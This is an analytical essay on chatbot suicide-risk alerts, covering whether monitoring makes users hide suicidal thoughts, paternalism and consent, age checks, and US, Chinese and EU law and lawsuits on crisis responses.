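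The police should be the last choice, since they can do the most harm and the user usually hasn't consented. In the Rock Hill rescue, a call was worth that risk because the man was already attempting suicide, the people trying to help couldn't find him, and Facebook had information that could get officers there in time. A user who writes that life feels pointless may need help just as much, but there is usually time for a counselor or a friend to talk to her first.

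## Whether being watched makes people hide what they feel

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he thinks about dying, and then learns that such messages can lead to an alert. He might keep using the chatbot for recipes but stop mentioning suicide. He might disguise his thoughts with a substitute word or attribute them to a character in a story. Or he might move to a service with fewer safeguards, or to a model on his own computer, where no company sees what he writes. In each case the company may lose its chance to alert anyone, and he may lose the helpline notice and the supportive reply.

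A company might not notice if users start hiding what they feel, because researchers test detectors only on what people write. If half of the people at risk stop writing openly, a detector that catches 90% of the other half reaches only 45% of everyone at risk, but still scores 90% in tests. The number of flags would also fall, which the company could mistake for an improvement in its users' mental health.

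Alerts can still be worthwhile if some people hide. Let h be the share of people at risk who would have written openly but hide because of alerts, and s the share of the others whose messages lead to an alert. If an alert does an average amount of good, A, and hiding does an average amount of harm, L, then alerts help people at risk overall when (1 − h)sA > hL, or equivalently when

h < sA/(sA + L).

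In the earlier example with human review, s was 81%. If A and L are equal, alerts do more good than harm when fewer than about 45% of people hide what they feel. If an alert does half as much good as hiding does harm, the limit falls to 29%. Nobody has measured A or L for chatbots, and the evidence on h is mostly indirect.

### What patients keep from therapists and doctors

The best evidence comes from health care, where patients have long known that talking about suicide can have consequences. Blanchard (2017), in *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy*, asked 107 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts to explain why in their own words. Fear of practical consequences came up in 73% of the answers, and 52% mentioned being hospitalized against their will. Only 28% mentioned shame or other painful emotions, 8% mentioned worry about other people finding out, and 8% mentioned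 wanting to remain free to end their lives.

Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, report similar results for 66 clients. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or controlled. That doesn't prove they would be, since people can't always predict their own behavior.

Of the 56 clients in the larger sample who feared hospitalization, nine also said they didn't mention suicide partly because their risk was low, so the fear wasn't limited to people in great danger. Some clients thought that any mention of suicide would get them locked up. Others had been in a hospital before and knew the rules better, but one of them still wondered what a therapist would count as an immediate risk: "A week, a month, a year?" A ChatGPT user with a trusted contact similarly can't easily tell whether her next message would count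 as what OpenAI calls "a serious safety concern".

People may also tell only part of the truth. In *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, one participant told her therapist about the thoughts but not her intent or plan, because she didn't want to end up in a hospital. If a chatbot user did the same, the detector would underestimate the danger even if it classified her message correctly, and she might get a helpline notice but no alert.

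Fear of consequences isn't always the main reason people hide suicidal thoughts. *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians* (Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had ever had such thoughts. The share who had ever hidden them from a clinician ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States. The most common type of reason, at 35.6%, was "negative internal experiences", which presumably includes shame. A company can't remove shame by changing its rules on alerts. The differences between countries also suggest that results from American patients may not apply to chatbot users elsewhere.

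For *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* (2019), Richards and colleagues interviewed 26 patients in Washington State who had reported no thoughts of self-harm on a health questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days. Some had feared stigma, an overreaction or a loss of control. One worried that the therapist might call his wife, and another disliked being "monitored or so closely watched". Richards and colleagues don't report how many feared hospitalization, so there is no figure to compare with Blanchard's 52%.

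But many of the 26 had no suicidal thoughts to hide when they filled in the form, and several made an unplanned attempt after drinking heavily. This is a point in favor of monitoring, because a questionnaire in a doctor's office can't detect a crisis that begins three weeks later, while a person may have a chatbot open when it starts. That advantage disappears if the person has learned not to mention suicidal thoughts to the chatbot.

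Patients' answers also depend on who asks. In *Who are the patients who deny suicidal intent* (2022), 10.4% of patients disclosed to research assistants and only 5.6% to clinicians. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them on the phone less than 24 hours later. Some of them may have felt better by then, but both results suggest that people are more open with a screen, or with somebody who has less power over them. If that is why they confide in a chatbot, they could become less open with one that can contact their family or the police.

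### Substitute words on social media

In 2012 Instagram restricted searches for some tags that promoted eating disorders and added warnings to others. *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Chancellor and colleagues, 2016) examined how users responded, using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), people largely stopped using the banned tags and switched to altered spellings. They created about 40 variants, on average, of each of the 17 restricted tags. Posts with the new spellings received 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals, and more often mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts.

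The restrictions didn't silence the community, but they may not have made it worse. The most committed users were probably the most likely to learn the new spellings, and their posts might have been more extreme and more popular even without the restrictions.

Besides getting around a filter, the altered spellings can also show that somebody belongs to a group. In *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) found that the spellings moved further from the original words over time and that newcomers used the most extreme versions. A person alone with a chatbot has no group to impress and no audience to find, so this part of the Instagram result may not apply to chatbots.

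In *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms*, Haime and Biddle (2025) tested substitute words for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders on Instagram, TikTok, Tumblr and Tellmi, a smaller mental health app for young people. When they searched for suicide and self-harm in plain words, the three large platforms showed sources of support and no posts. At least one substitute word brought up posts on every platform. On the three large platforms, substitute words led to more graphic and harmful posts, and to further substitute words. On Tellmi, where people do all the moderation, the posts were harmless. Human moderators can usually tell what a post is about even when it uses substitute words. Chatbot classifiers that score meaning should also handle substitutes better than a list of banned words does.

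Some people avoid the word "suicide" because they find the subject hard to talk about, not because they are trying to fool a filter. *Words Left Unspoken* interviewed people supporting a relative or friend who had survived a suicide attempt, and some of them avoided the word altogether, probably because of stigma. A chatbot that treated every indirect phrase as an attempt at deception would misjudge people like these.

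Researchers at Georgia Tech suggested that Instagram let people search for the tags but show them links to organizations that can help. This is similar to a helpline notice, and it gives people much less reason to invent new spellings.

### A private code, fiction and other chatbots

When Stamatis and colleagues audited the mental health chatbot Ash, they found a user who had a private code of shapes, symbols and colors for self-harm, suicidal thoughts and how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed the messages because none of them referred openly to suicide. The chatbot itself recognized the code and offered crisis resources.

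The user had discussed the code's meaning with Ash and had agreed to share data for research, so the code may have been a way to say something painful without using the words, rather than a disguise. The case is better evidence that classifiers need context than that monitoring makes people hide what they feel. A classifier with access to the earlier explanation might have caught the later messages. But if the user had started a new conversation, the company would have had to carry the explanation over, which means keeping more of the private information that makes some users cautious.

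Fiction is harder to interpret. A man who writes about a suicidal character may be describing himself, testing how the chatbot reacts, or working on a novel. The chatbot can at least ask whether any of it is about him. He may say no, but a calm, unthreatening question gives him less reason to lie than a warning about an alert. Some people present requests for dangerous information as fiction or hypotheticals. Stamatis and colleagues included such requests in one of their tests, and all the models handled nearly all of them safely. Results on another of their tests were less reassuring, so companies can't treat the problem as solved.

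There is hardly any evidence on how many people would move to another chatbot. Haime and Biddle mention the risk that users will leave regulated spaces for less moderated ones, but they didn't measure it. The harm would depend on where people went. DeepSeek-V3.2, which anyone can download, rarely gave harmful replies in Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues' tests. Someone who ran it privately might still get a decent answer, though probably no helpline banner. The companion apps that Liao and colleagues tested seldom referred anyone to crisis services, so a person who left ChatGPT for one of them to avoid an alert to his sister could end up much worse off.

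### What chatbot users say

No published survey appears to have asked people directly whether alerts would change what they tell a chatbot. The closest is *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, the survey of people with recent mental health problems. When asked why they had turned to AI instead of a person, 62.4% said they didn't want to burden or worry anyone, 53% feared being judged or misunderstood, and 21.3% feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant's husband has Alzheimer's and would have nobody to look after him if the participant were hospitalized.

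Blanchard's therapy clients had different reasons. They mostly feared being sent to hospital and seldom mentioned other people finding out. His results suggest that a chatbot able to call the police would lead more people to hide what they feel than one that could only write to a friend. But many people use chatbots because they don't want to worry their friends, so an alert to a friend might make many of them hide their feelings too. Letting users choose the friend should help, though someone who feels like a burden may not want to choose anyone.

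The survey also asked participants to rank six ways a chatbot could respond to a statement about wanting to die. Participants without suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked the responses that offered crisis resources or a human an average of 1.30 places above those that continued the conversation. The gap was 0.54 places among those who had had such thoughts, and only 0.07 among those with two or more signs of serious risk, the people for whom a company would most want to step in. However, participants were answering about an imagined conversation, and a handover to a human isn't the same as an alert.

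A small average effect could therefore mask a large effect among people at high risk. Suppose alerts lead 5% of 900 lower-risk people and 40% of 100 high-risk people to hide what they feel. Only 8.5% hide their feelings overall, which would look acceptable by the formula above, but the company misses 40 of the 100 people it most needed to reach.

An alert may reveal both what a teenager feels and that they confided in a chatbot about it. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. Of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63.3% had told nobody about it, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult. The experts interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) worried that constant oversight by parents would destroy the openness that makes such a chatbot useful.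 One thought that young people would feel "like they're just being monitored". But the experts accepted that explicit self-harm or suicidal thoughts justify telling a parent, while ordinary sadness or loneliness does not. A narrow rule like that should also lead teenagers to hide less than a broad one would, provided they know about it and believe it.

### Why many people may keep talking

In October 2025, a month after introducing alerts to parents, OpenAI estimated that more than a million people a week were still writing openly about suicidal plans or intent. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), people with mental health disorders who used chatbots barely mentioned privacy, which surprised the researchers.

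This shows that monitoring hasn't stopped people from confiding in chatbots, but many of them may not know they are being monitored. NPR's reporters had never seen a notice about Trusted Contact, and Christakis found that only Google warns users in its interface that people may read their chats. Someone who doesn't know about alerts can't be deterred by them, but may stop confiding after the first alert arrives.

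Some users want the chatbot to bring in other people. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, 21.8% of participants ranked an immediate connection to a human first among the six responses, although 24.8% ranked it last. Among participants whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support, 97.9% approved, though some apparently only in certain situations. A suggestion leaves the choice with the user, so their approval is better evidence for referrals than for alerts.

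Fears about disclosure can also be wrong. A writer for Speaking of Suicide (2025) recalls hiding suicidal thoughts for fear of harsh judgment, then finding that people weren't harsh. In *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, clinicians who treat military clients say they explain early on that suicidal thoughts don't automatically lead to hospitalization, and promise that there will be no surprises. A chatbot could explain its rules just as plainly. Users who wrongly believe that it calls the police might then open up, while others who hadn't known about alerts might become more guarded. Which group is larger depends on what users believe now, which a company could find out with a short survey. No explanation will reassure people who keep quiet because they don't want to be stopped.

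### An experiment that would measure it

A company can't measure how often users hide suicidal thoughts from its chat logs alone, because a user who still has those thoughts but has stopped mentioning them looks the same as one who has recovered. It needs a second source of information, as in the study that compared what patients told research assistants with what they told clinicians.

Outside researchers could recruit adults who have recently had suicidal thoughts, use a chatbot regularly and are willing to name a trusted contact. They would randomly assign participants to three groups. The first would get only helpline notices, the second would get notices plus alerts to their contact, and the third would get the same as the second plus a clear explanation of what does and doesn't trigger an alert. The researchers would tell everyone truthfully which rules applied to them. For two months,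 participants would answer short confidential surveys about whether they had had suicidal thoughts, whether they had told the chatbot, and whether they had used a different one instead. The main result would be the share of people with suicidal thoughts who had kept them from the chatbot.

If 50% of such people told the chatbot under notices alone and 40% did so under alerts, a trial with about 390 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial should also record whether participants got help from anyone, since alerts could reduce disclosure and still do more good than harm.

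The result would probably understate the problem. The people most afraid of alerts wouldn't join. The researchers would also need their own plan for participants in immediate danger, which might lead some participants to hide their thoughts from the survey too.

Meta could get a rougher answer without a new trial. It introduced alerts about teenagers' conversations with Meta AI in four countries before the rest, so it could check whether open references to self-harm fell more in those countries than in the others. A fall right after parents and teenagers learned about the alerts would suggest that teenagers were hiding what they felt, because their mental health is unlikely to improve that suddenly in only those four countries. But Meta would still need a confidential survey to learn whether the teenagers who stopped mentioning self-harm were the ones in most danger.

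## Who should decide: consent, age and the law

Even if a trial showed that a man is safer when a chatbot company writes to his sister against his wishes, it would not settle whether the company should be allowed to do so. Some people would allow it if the gain in safety were large enough. Others think adults have the right to make decisions about their own lives, however badly those decisions turn out.

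### Soft and hard paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good isn't a sufficient reason. But he also argued that a bystander may pull back a man about to step onto a bridge that is certain to give way, if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should only warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think properly.

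In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism permits intervening when a dangerous choice isn't voluntary, for instance because the person is misinformed, drunk or severely ill. It also permits intervening briefly to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Hard paternalism permits overriding even an informed and considered choice because it is bad for the person. Feinberg defended only the soft kind, but he thought that the graver and more permanent the harm, the more certain we should be that the choice is voluntary.

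A soft paternalist can therefore support much of what chatbot companies do. A helpline notice doesn't override the user's choice, and asking a user directly about suicide is the kind of brief check Feinberg had in mind. Sending an alert the user doesn't want requires some reason to doubt that they are deciding freely. A risk score isn't such a reason, because it estimates how much danger someone is in, and a person can be in great danger while thinking clearly.

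### A passing crisis, a long-standing wish and assisted dying

Suppose a man has been drinking since his wife left him that afternoon, and he writes that he will end his life tonight. Both kinds of paternalism support stepping in, since he may well no longer want to die in a few days. A 2002 review by Owens, Horrocks and House found that, more than nine years after being treated for self-harm, about 7% of people had died by suicide. This fits the view that many crises pass, though some of the people treated hadn't wanted to die when they harmed themselves.

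A harder case is a woman who has had suicidal thoughts most weeks for 20 years and tells the chatbot about them on bad days, with no plan to act. The chatbot has a good reason to ask about her safety, but the reasons for alerting her brother are weak and would be weaker still the fortieth time. An alert overrides her choice about whom to tell, which is separate from the choice of whether to live. She may have thought carefully about whom to tell and have good reasons for her decision.

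If she does decide to act, having felt this way for a long time doesn't prove that her choice is voluntary, because depression can also last for years. A soft paternalist would still want to check. If several psychiatrists found her judgment sound, a soft paternalist would have to let her decide, but a hard paternalist would still try to stop her. Even a perfectly accurate classifier could not settle that disagreement.

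Where assisted dying is legal, the law partly settles who should decide. Oregon and California let terminally ill adults ask a doctor for help to die, and neither state legally counts such a death as suicide. Doctors must check that the patient is eligible, capable of deciding and acting voluntarily, which is what a soft paternalist would ask for. When a 71-year-old in Oregon with terminal cancer asks a chatbot how to begin, it should explain the process and help her prepare to talk to her doctor. Alerting her son would reveal a private medical decision that she may still be considering.

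The chatbot can't verify the patient's diagnosis, and a 30-year-old with severe depression could tell it the same story. It can give both users the same response, explaining the legal process but withholding instructions for self-harm. The patient doesn't need those instructions from the chatbot because her doctors handle the rest of the process, and the 30-year-old learns only how to reach a doctor.

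### Agreeing in advance

A psychiatric advance directive is a document in which someone who is well states what care they would want or refuse in a future crisis. It may also name a person to make decisions for them. Such a directive could reconcile supporters of intervention with supporters of autonomy, because it lets somebody step in with the person's real consent.

Directives have done fairly well in psychiatry. Tinland and colleagues (2022) ran a French trial with 394 people who had serious mental illnesses and had recently been hospitalized against their will. Some of them wrote a directive with help from a peer worker, someone who had also experienced mental illness. Over the next year, 27% of that group were hospitalized involuntarily again, compared with 40% of the others. The peer workers' support may account for part of the difference.

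Few people write a psychiatric advance directive without guidance. In an American trial by Swanson and colleagues (2006), 61% of patients completed one when a trained person guided them, but only 3% did when they just received information. OpenAI's Trusted Contact is much quicker to set up than a directive, but nobody guides the user through it, so low enrollment wouldn't show that people don't want it.

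A directive can also be more specific than Trusted Contact, because the person writing it chooses what triggers an alert. The woman with long-standing thoughts might ask for an alert only if she mentions a plan, and name an ex-husband who must never be told. Such rules would be difficult to write into software, but a human reviewer could read three sentences of instructions before deciding.

The hardest case is a user who changes her mind about her crisis contact. She can currently remove him at any time, including during the crisis she named him for. A stricter version could delay removals by two days, which would hold her to her earlier choice. But she may want to remove him because he has started threatening her. The delay should therefore apply only if she chose it beforehand, and a reviewer should be able to waive it if she says she is afraid of him.

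Advance consent would narrow the dispute but wouldn't end it. Even if OpenAI had asked every adult to consent to alerts when they opened an account, someone like Sophie Rottenberg might have refused, and her mother might still have wanted the alert.

### Why age matters, and what it costs to check

Most people in this debate accept more intervention for minors. Mill excluded children from his harm principle, and teenagers tend to be more impulsive than adults and have had less time to learn that a terrible week can end. Parents are also legally responsible for them. But the law lets some minors make their own decisions about care. In California, a sufficiently mature 12-year-old can consent to outpatient counseling, though the therapist must involve a parent unless, after talking to the child, she judges it inappropriate.

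A chatbot company can't apply different rules to minors unless it can tell which users are minors. OpenAI estimates age from signals such as how long an account has existed and what time of day its owner is active. If it isn't confident that a user is an adult, it gives them the teenage version of ChatGPT. Adults can correct a mistake by proving their age, for example with a selfie. Sam Altman acknowledged in 2025 that asking for identification compromises adults' privacy, but he thought the trade-off was worthwhile.

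Even a fairly accurate system would misjudge many adults. Suppose that 10% of a billion users are under 18, and that the system recognizes 90% of them but mistakes 2% of adults for minors. Then 90 million minors and 18 million adults would get the teenage version, so one in six of its users would be an adult. The other 10 million minors would get the adult version, without the extra protection.

For most adults mistaken for minors, the error is a nuisance. It is more serious for someone who confides in a chatbot because he can stay anonymous, and who must now submit a picture of his face to prove his age. OpenAI also says it may contact the authorities about a suicidal minor in imminent danger, a step it doesn't take for adults, so it might do this to an adult it has misjudged. Proof of age can also leak. In 2025 the messaging service Discord reported that a breach at a contractor may have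 exposed identity documents from about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age.

### What American law requires

New York passed the first American law on how companion chatbots must respond to suicidal users. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) is the official text. California followed with *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) and then *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026), which covers users under 18 and is named after Adam Raine. The table compares these laws with China's national rules.

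| Law | In force | What a company must do about a suicidal user | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 5, 2025 | Try to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services | Up to $15,000 a day, through the attorney general |
| California's SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Maintain and publish a crisis protocol that includes referrals | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
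| California's SB 1119, for minors | Mostly July 1, 2027 | Refer the user; in an imminent crisis, notify a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a helpline | Up to $15,000 per child for each intentional violation; harmed children and their parents can also sue |
| China's interim measures | July 15, 2026 | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact if the user's life is clearly in danger | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) and suspension of the service |

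New York's law and SB 243 follow the second of the four views, since they require companies to show users where to find help without telling anyone else. They still require some monitoring, and ZwillGen, a law firm, thinks SB 243 may lead companies to scan conversations in real time.

It isn't always clear which chatbots these laws cover. SB 243 applies to systems that give human-like replies and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with exceptions such as customer service bots. That definition could easily include ChatGPT. Several other states' laws cover only chatbots that ask personal or emotional questions without prompting, so a company has a better argument that its general assistant is exempt if the assistant only replies to users.

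From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must describe their protocols and count the crisis referrals they showed in the previous year. The reports will be public and won't identify users. They will be useful, but the count won't show how many people used a helpline. A company that shows many unnecessary referrals could also look more diligent than one with a better detector.

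SB 1119 requires chatbot companies to act only on a "credible and imminent threat" of self-harm. The company can then either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach 988 or a similar helpline. If it notifies the parent, it must also tell the child. News coverage has made the law sound stricter. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that a company must alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law, which it could largely satisfy with features it already has.

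SB 1119 limits minors by default to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, and only a linked parent can change this. To identify minors, a company can use the age information that another California law will require phones and app stores to supply. Adults should lose little privacy this way, though a child using a parent's phone may be mistaken for an adult. If the company doesn't use that information, it must apply the children's protections to everyone, and adults who want more than two hours a day will have to show that they aren't minors.

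SB 1119 also seems to leave a timing gap. It deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it should take effect in January 2027 under California's usual practice, but most of the replacement rules begin six months later.

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts 12 states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026 but names only 11. Two, New York and California, first acted in 2025. The other nine are Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. All the laws require a crisis protocol, which must also cover threats against other people in Connecticut and Rhode Island, and eating disorders in Georgia and Washington. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill. The Oregon and Washington laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according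 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

Congress hasn't agreed on a national rule. The House passed a children's online safety package by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026, but without the duty of care that senators consider essential, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. A Senate committee then advanced four bills, some of which deal with chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff have proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, described in Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

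The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes another federal proposal, the CHATBOT Act, arguing that it would force one parenting model on every family (Mullin, 2026). Parents differ on how much privacy a 15-year-old should have, and a federal default would settle some of that for them.

### When a parent is the danger

In a 2021 survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 11% of American high school students said that a parent or another adult at home had physically abused them during the pandemic. Abuse at home may be the reason some of these teenagers have suicidal thoughts, so a rule that always alerts a parent would put some of them at greater risk.

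SB 1119 partly accounts for the risk that notifying a parent could seriously harm the child. In that case, the company shouldn't notify the parent and can direct the child to a helpline instead. Its chatbot may also give the child information about abuse. But a reviewer can apply the exception only if the child has mentioned the danger, and children often hide abuse. The company must warn teenagers with linked accounts that a parent may get a notification, which at least gives them a reason to mention the danger.

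Another part of the law has no such exception. If a company knows that a child has seriously harmed herself as a result of her conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent "if practicable". It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, and SB 1119 preserves any rights parents already have to request their child's personal data. A violent father might learn that his daughter had harmed herself and then ask to read what she wrote about him. A court or regulator might decide that notifying him wasn't practicable, but it would be much safer for the legislature to repeat the exception here.

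A California therapist who suspects that a parent is abusing a child has to report it to the authorities. SB 1119 doesn't give chatbot companies this duty, and extending it to them would be risky. An abuse classifier would also produce false alarms, and a false report can bring investigators into a safe home. Offering a teenager a confidential conversation with a counselor would be a better first step. The counselor can ask who is at home and whether she trusts an aunt or a teacher.

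### China's rules on human-like chatbots

China goes much further than New York or California. Its rules cover adults as well as children and require companies to contact someone other than the user. According to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, Article 12 requires companies to collect users' ages and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. Article 13 requires chatbots to respond to extreme emotion with calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows that their life is in danger, for example from suicide or self-harm, the company must intervene and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact.

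A draft from December 2025 also required companies to pass suicide cases to a human operator, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The final version, which the government issued on April 10, 2026, doesn't mention a human takeover. It requires "necessary measures", so a company could use human operators or rely on automated help and a message to the contact. Dropping the requirement makes the rules cheaper to follow and may mean fewer strangers read private chats. It also removes the person most likely to notice a false alarm before the company messages the contact.

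Chinese companies must ask for an emergency contact as part of registration. An adult user who supplies a name is giving something a little like advance consent, but consent is weak when people must give it to use a service at all. ChatGPT users, by contrast, can decline to name a Trusted Contact and keep using the service. The Chinese rules also bar companies from passing conversations to third parties without the user's explicit consent or a legal basis, and they let users copy or delete their chat histories.

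China's rules for AI companions and emotional interaction services apply only to services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they exclude question-answering tools and work assistants without such interaction, and probably don't apply to foreign providers. The rules may therefore not cover someone who tells a work assistant that he wants to die.

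China's biggest companies responded to the new rules by removing their AI companions. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that Doubao and Qwen announced in early July that they would shut down their custom characters around July 15, when the rules took effect. The two apps had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users, respectively. Some users had modeled a character on a dead relative, and they had about ten days to say goodbye. Smaller apps kept running, so the rules may lead some lonely users to companies with fewer people available to handle a crisis.

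### Health data in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data about physical or mental health. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that such protection also covers data that reveal sensitive information indirectly. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though the customer might be buying them for someone else. A suicide risk score that a company infers about a user is therefore probably health data, possibly even when the score is wrong.

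Under the GDPR, companies can't process data about a person's health unless a specific exception applies. One exception protects a person's "vital interests", but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent. Someone who is typing to a chatbot usually can consent, so this exception is a poor basis for screening every conversation. It fits much better when a user writes that he has harmed himself and then stops replying. A company could also rely on a national or EU law that authorizes screening for an important public interest, if one existed.

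Explicit consent is usually the safest legal basis for crisis detection, and it requires more than accepting a long list of terms. The GDPR therefore favors opt-in systems. It also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, which is a good reason to have a human reviewer approve each alert. Strict privacy rules can also mean that nobody looks for people in danger. Facebook, for example, left Europe out when it extended its suicide screening to other countries.

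Europeans also have rights over what a company records about them. A playwright in Lyon could ask OpenAI for a copy of her safety summary and demand a correction if it described her character's despair as her own. American users' rights of this kind are generally weaker and vary by state.

### Where the lawsuits stand

No American court appears to have decided after a trial whether a chatbot company is liable for a user's suicide. The case that got furthest was Megan Garcia's 2024 lawsuit in Florida against Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims go ahead, including the claim that the app was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and others, without disclosing the terms.

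The settlement resolved the families' claims but left the main legal question open. Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 makes a ruling against the company less likely, because a bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits and turns the people suing into creditors.

The Raine family's case against OpenAI and Altman could therefore matter more. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and argued that he had broken its terms of use, which prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm and required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission. If a court accepted this argument, a user's agreement to the terms would protect the company when he was least able to keep to them. In November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits accusing OpenAI of causing suicides or severe psychological harm.

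Federal regulators have been slow to act. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to provide information about companion chatbots. Nearly a year later, Just Security found that the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

### How liability shapes the reply

Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns companies that chatbot decisions that used to be about user experience now carry regulatory and litigation risk. The safest reply for the company may not be the safest for the user. Suppose, hypothetically, that out of 100,000 suicidal users, 100 would die if the chatbot gave a fixed referral and ended the conversation, and 80 would die if it kept talking. In five of those 80 cases, the chatbot would have written something harmful. Talking would save 20 lives, but those five families would have a transcript to show a jury, while the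 families of people who died after a referral would have much less evidence against the company.

The company would have the same incentive even if the real numbers were quite different and talking saved no one. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had blocked its chatbots from discussing suicide or self-harm with teenagers and directed the teenagers to expert resources instead. That may have been a sensible precaution for chatbots that handled such conversations badly, but it was also the policy least likely to produce a damaging transcript.

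SB 1119 may push companies the same way. It requires them to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to treat a minor's mental health or encouraging a minor to rely on it for emotional support. Helping a 16-year-old write a safety plan could be seen as doing both, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the referral. The law also requires a company to preserve the relevant conversations if it notifies a parent, but not if it only offers a helpline connection. A company worried that those conversations could become evidence therefore has a small reason to prefer the helpline, whichever option is better for the child.

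Monitoring creates legal risk as well. According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. A flag shows that the company could have known about the danger, which gives a company that doesn't intend to act a reason not to monitor. Companies that do monitor have a reason to send needless alerts, because they will want to show that they acted. People harmed by an alert could also sue, but a frightened teenager is less likely to do so than a bereaved family.

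Lawmakers could change these incentives with a safe harbor, a rule that shields companies from some lawsuits if they meet a set standard. Neither California law offers one. Both add to companies' existing legal duties, so a company can follow its crisis protocol fully and still lose in court. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots gives companies a limited defense if they write, follow and file a safety policy. Kaveladze and colleagues propose safe harbors for crisis support and also want developers to cooperate with independent audits.

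A standard that required only a helpline number would protect the template that Kaveladze and colleagues want to replace. A better standard would require outside tests of long conversations and published figures on how many people use the help they are offered. Families should also be able to overturn the protection with evidence that the company knew about a serious fault, for example that it released a new model despite knowing that it handled long conversations much worse than the last one.
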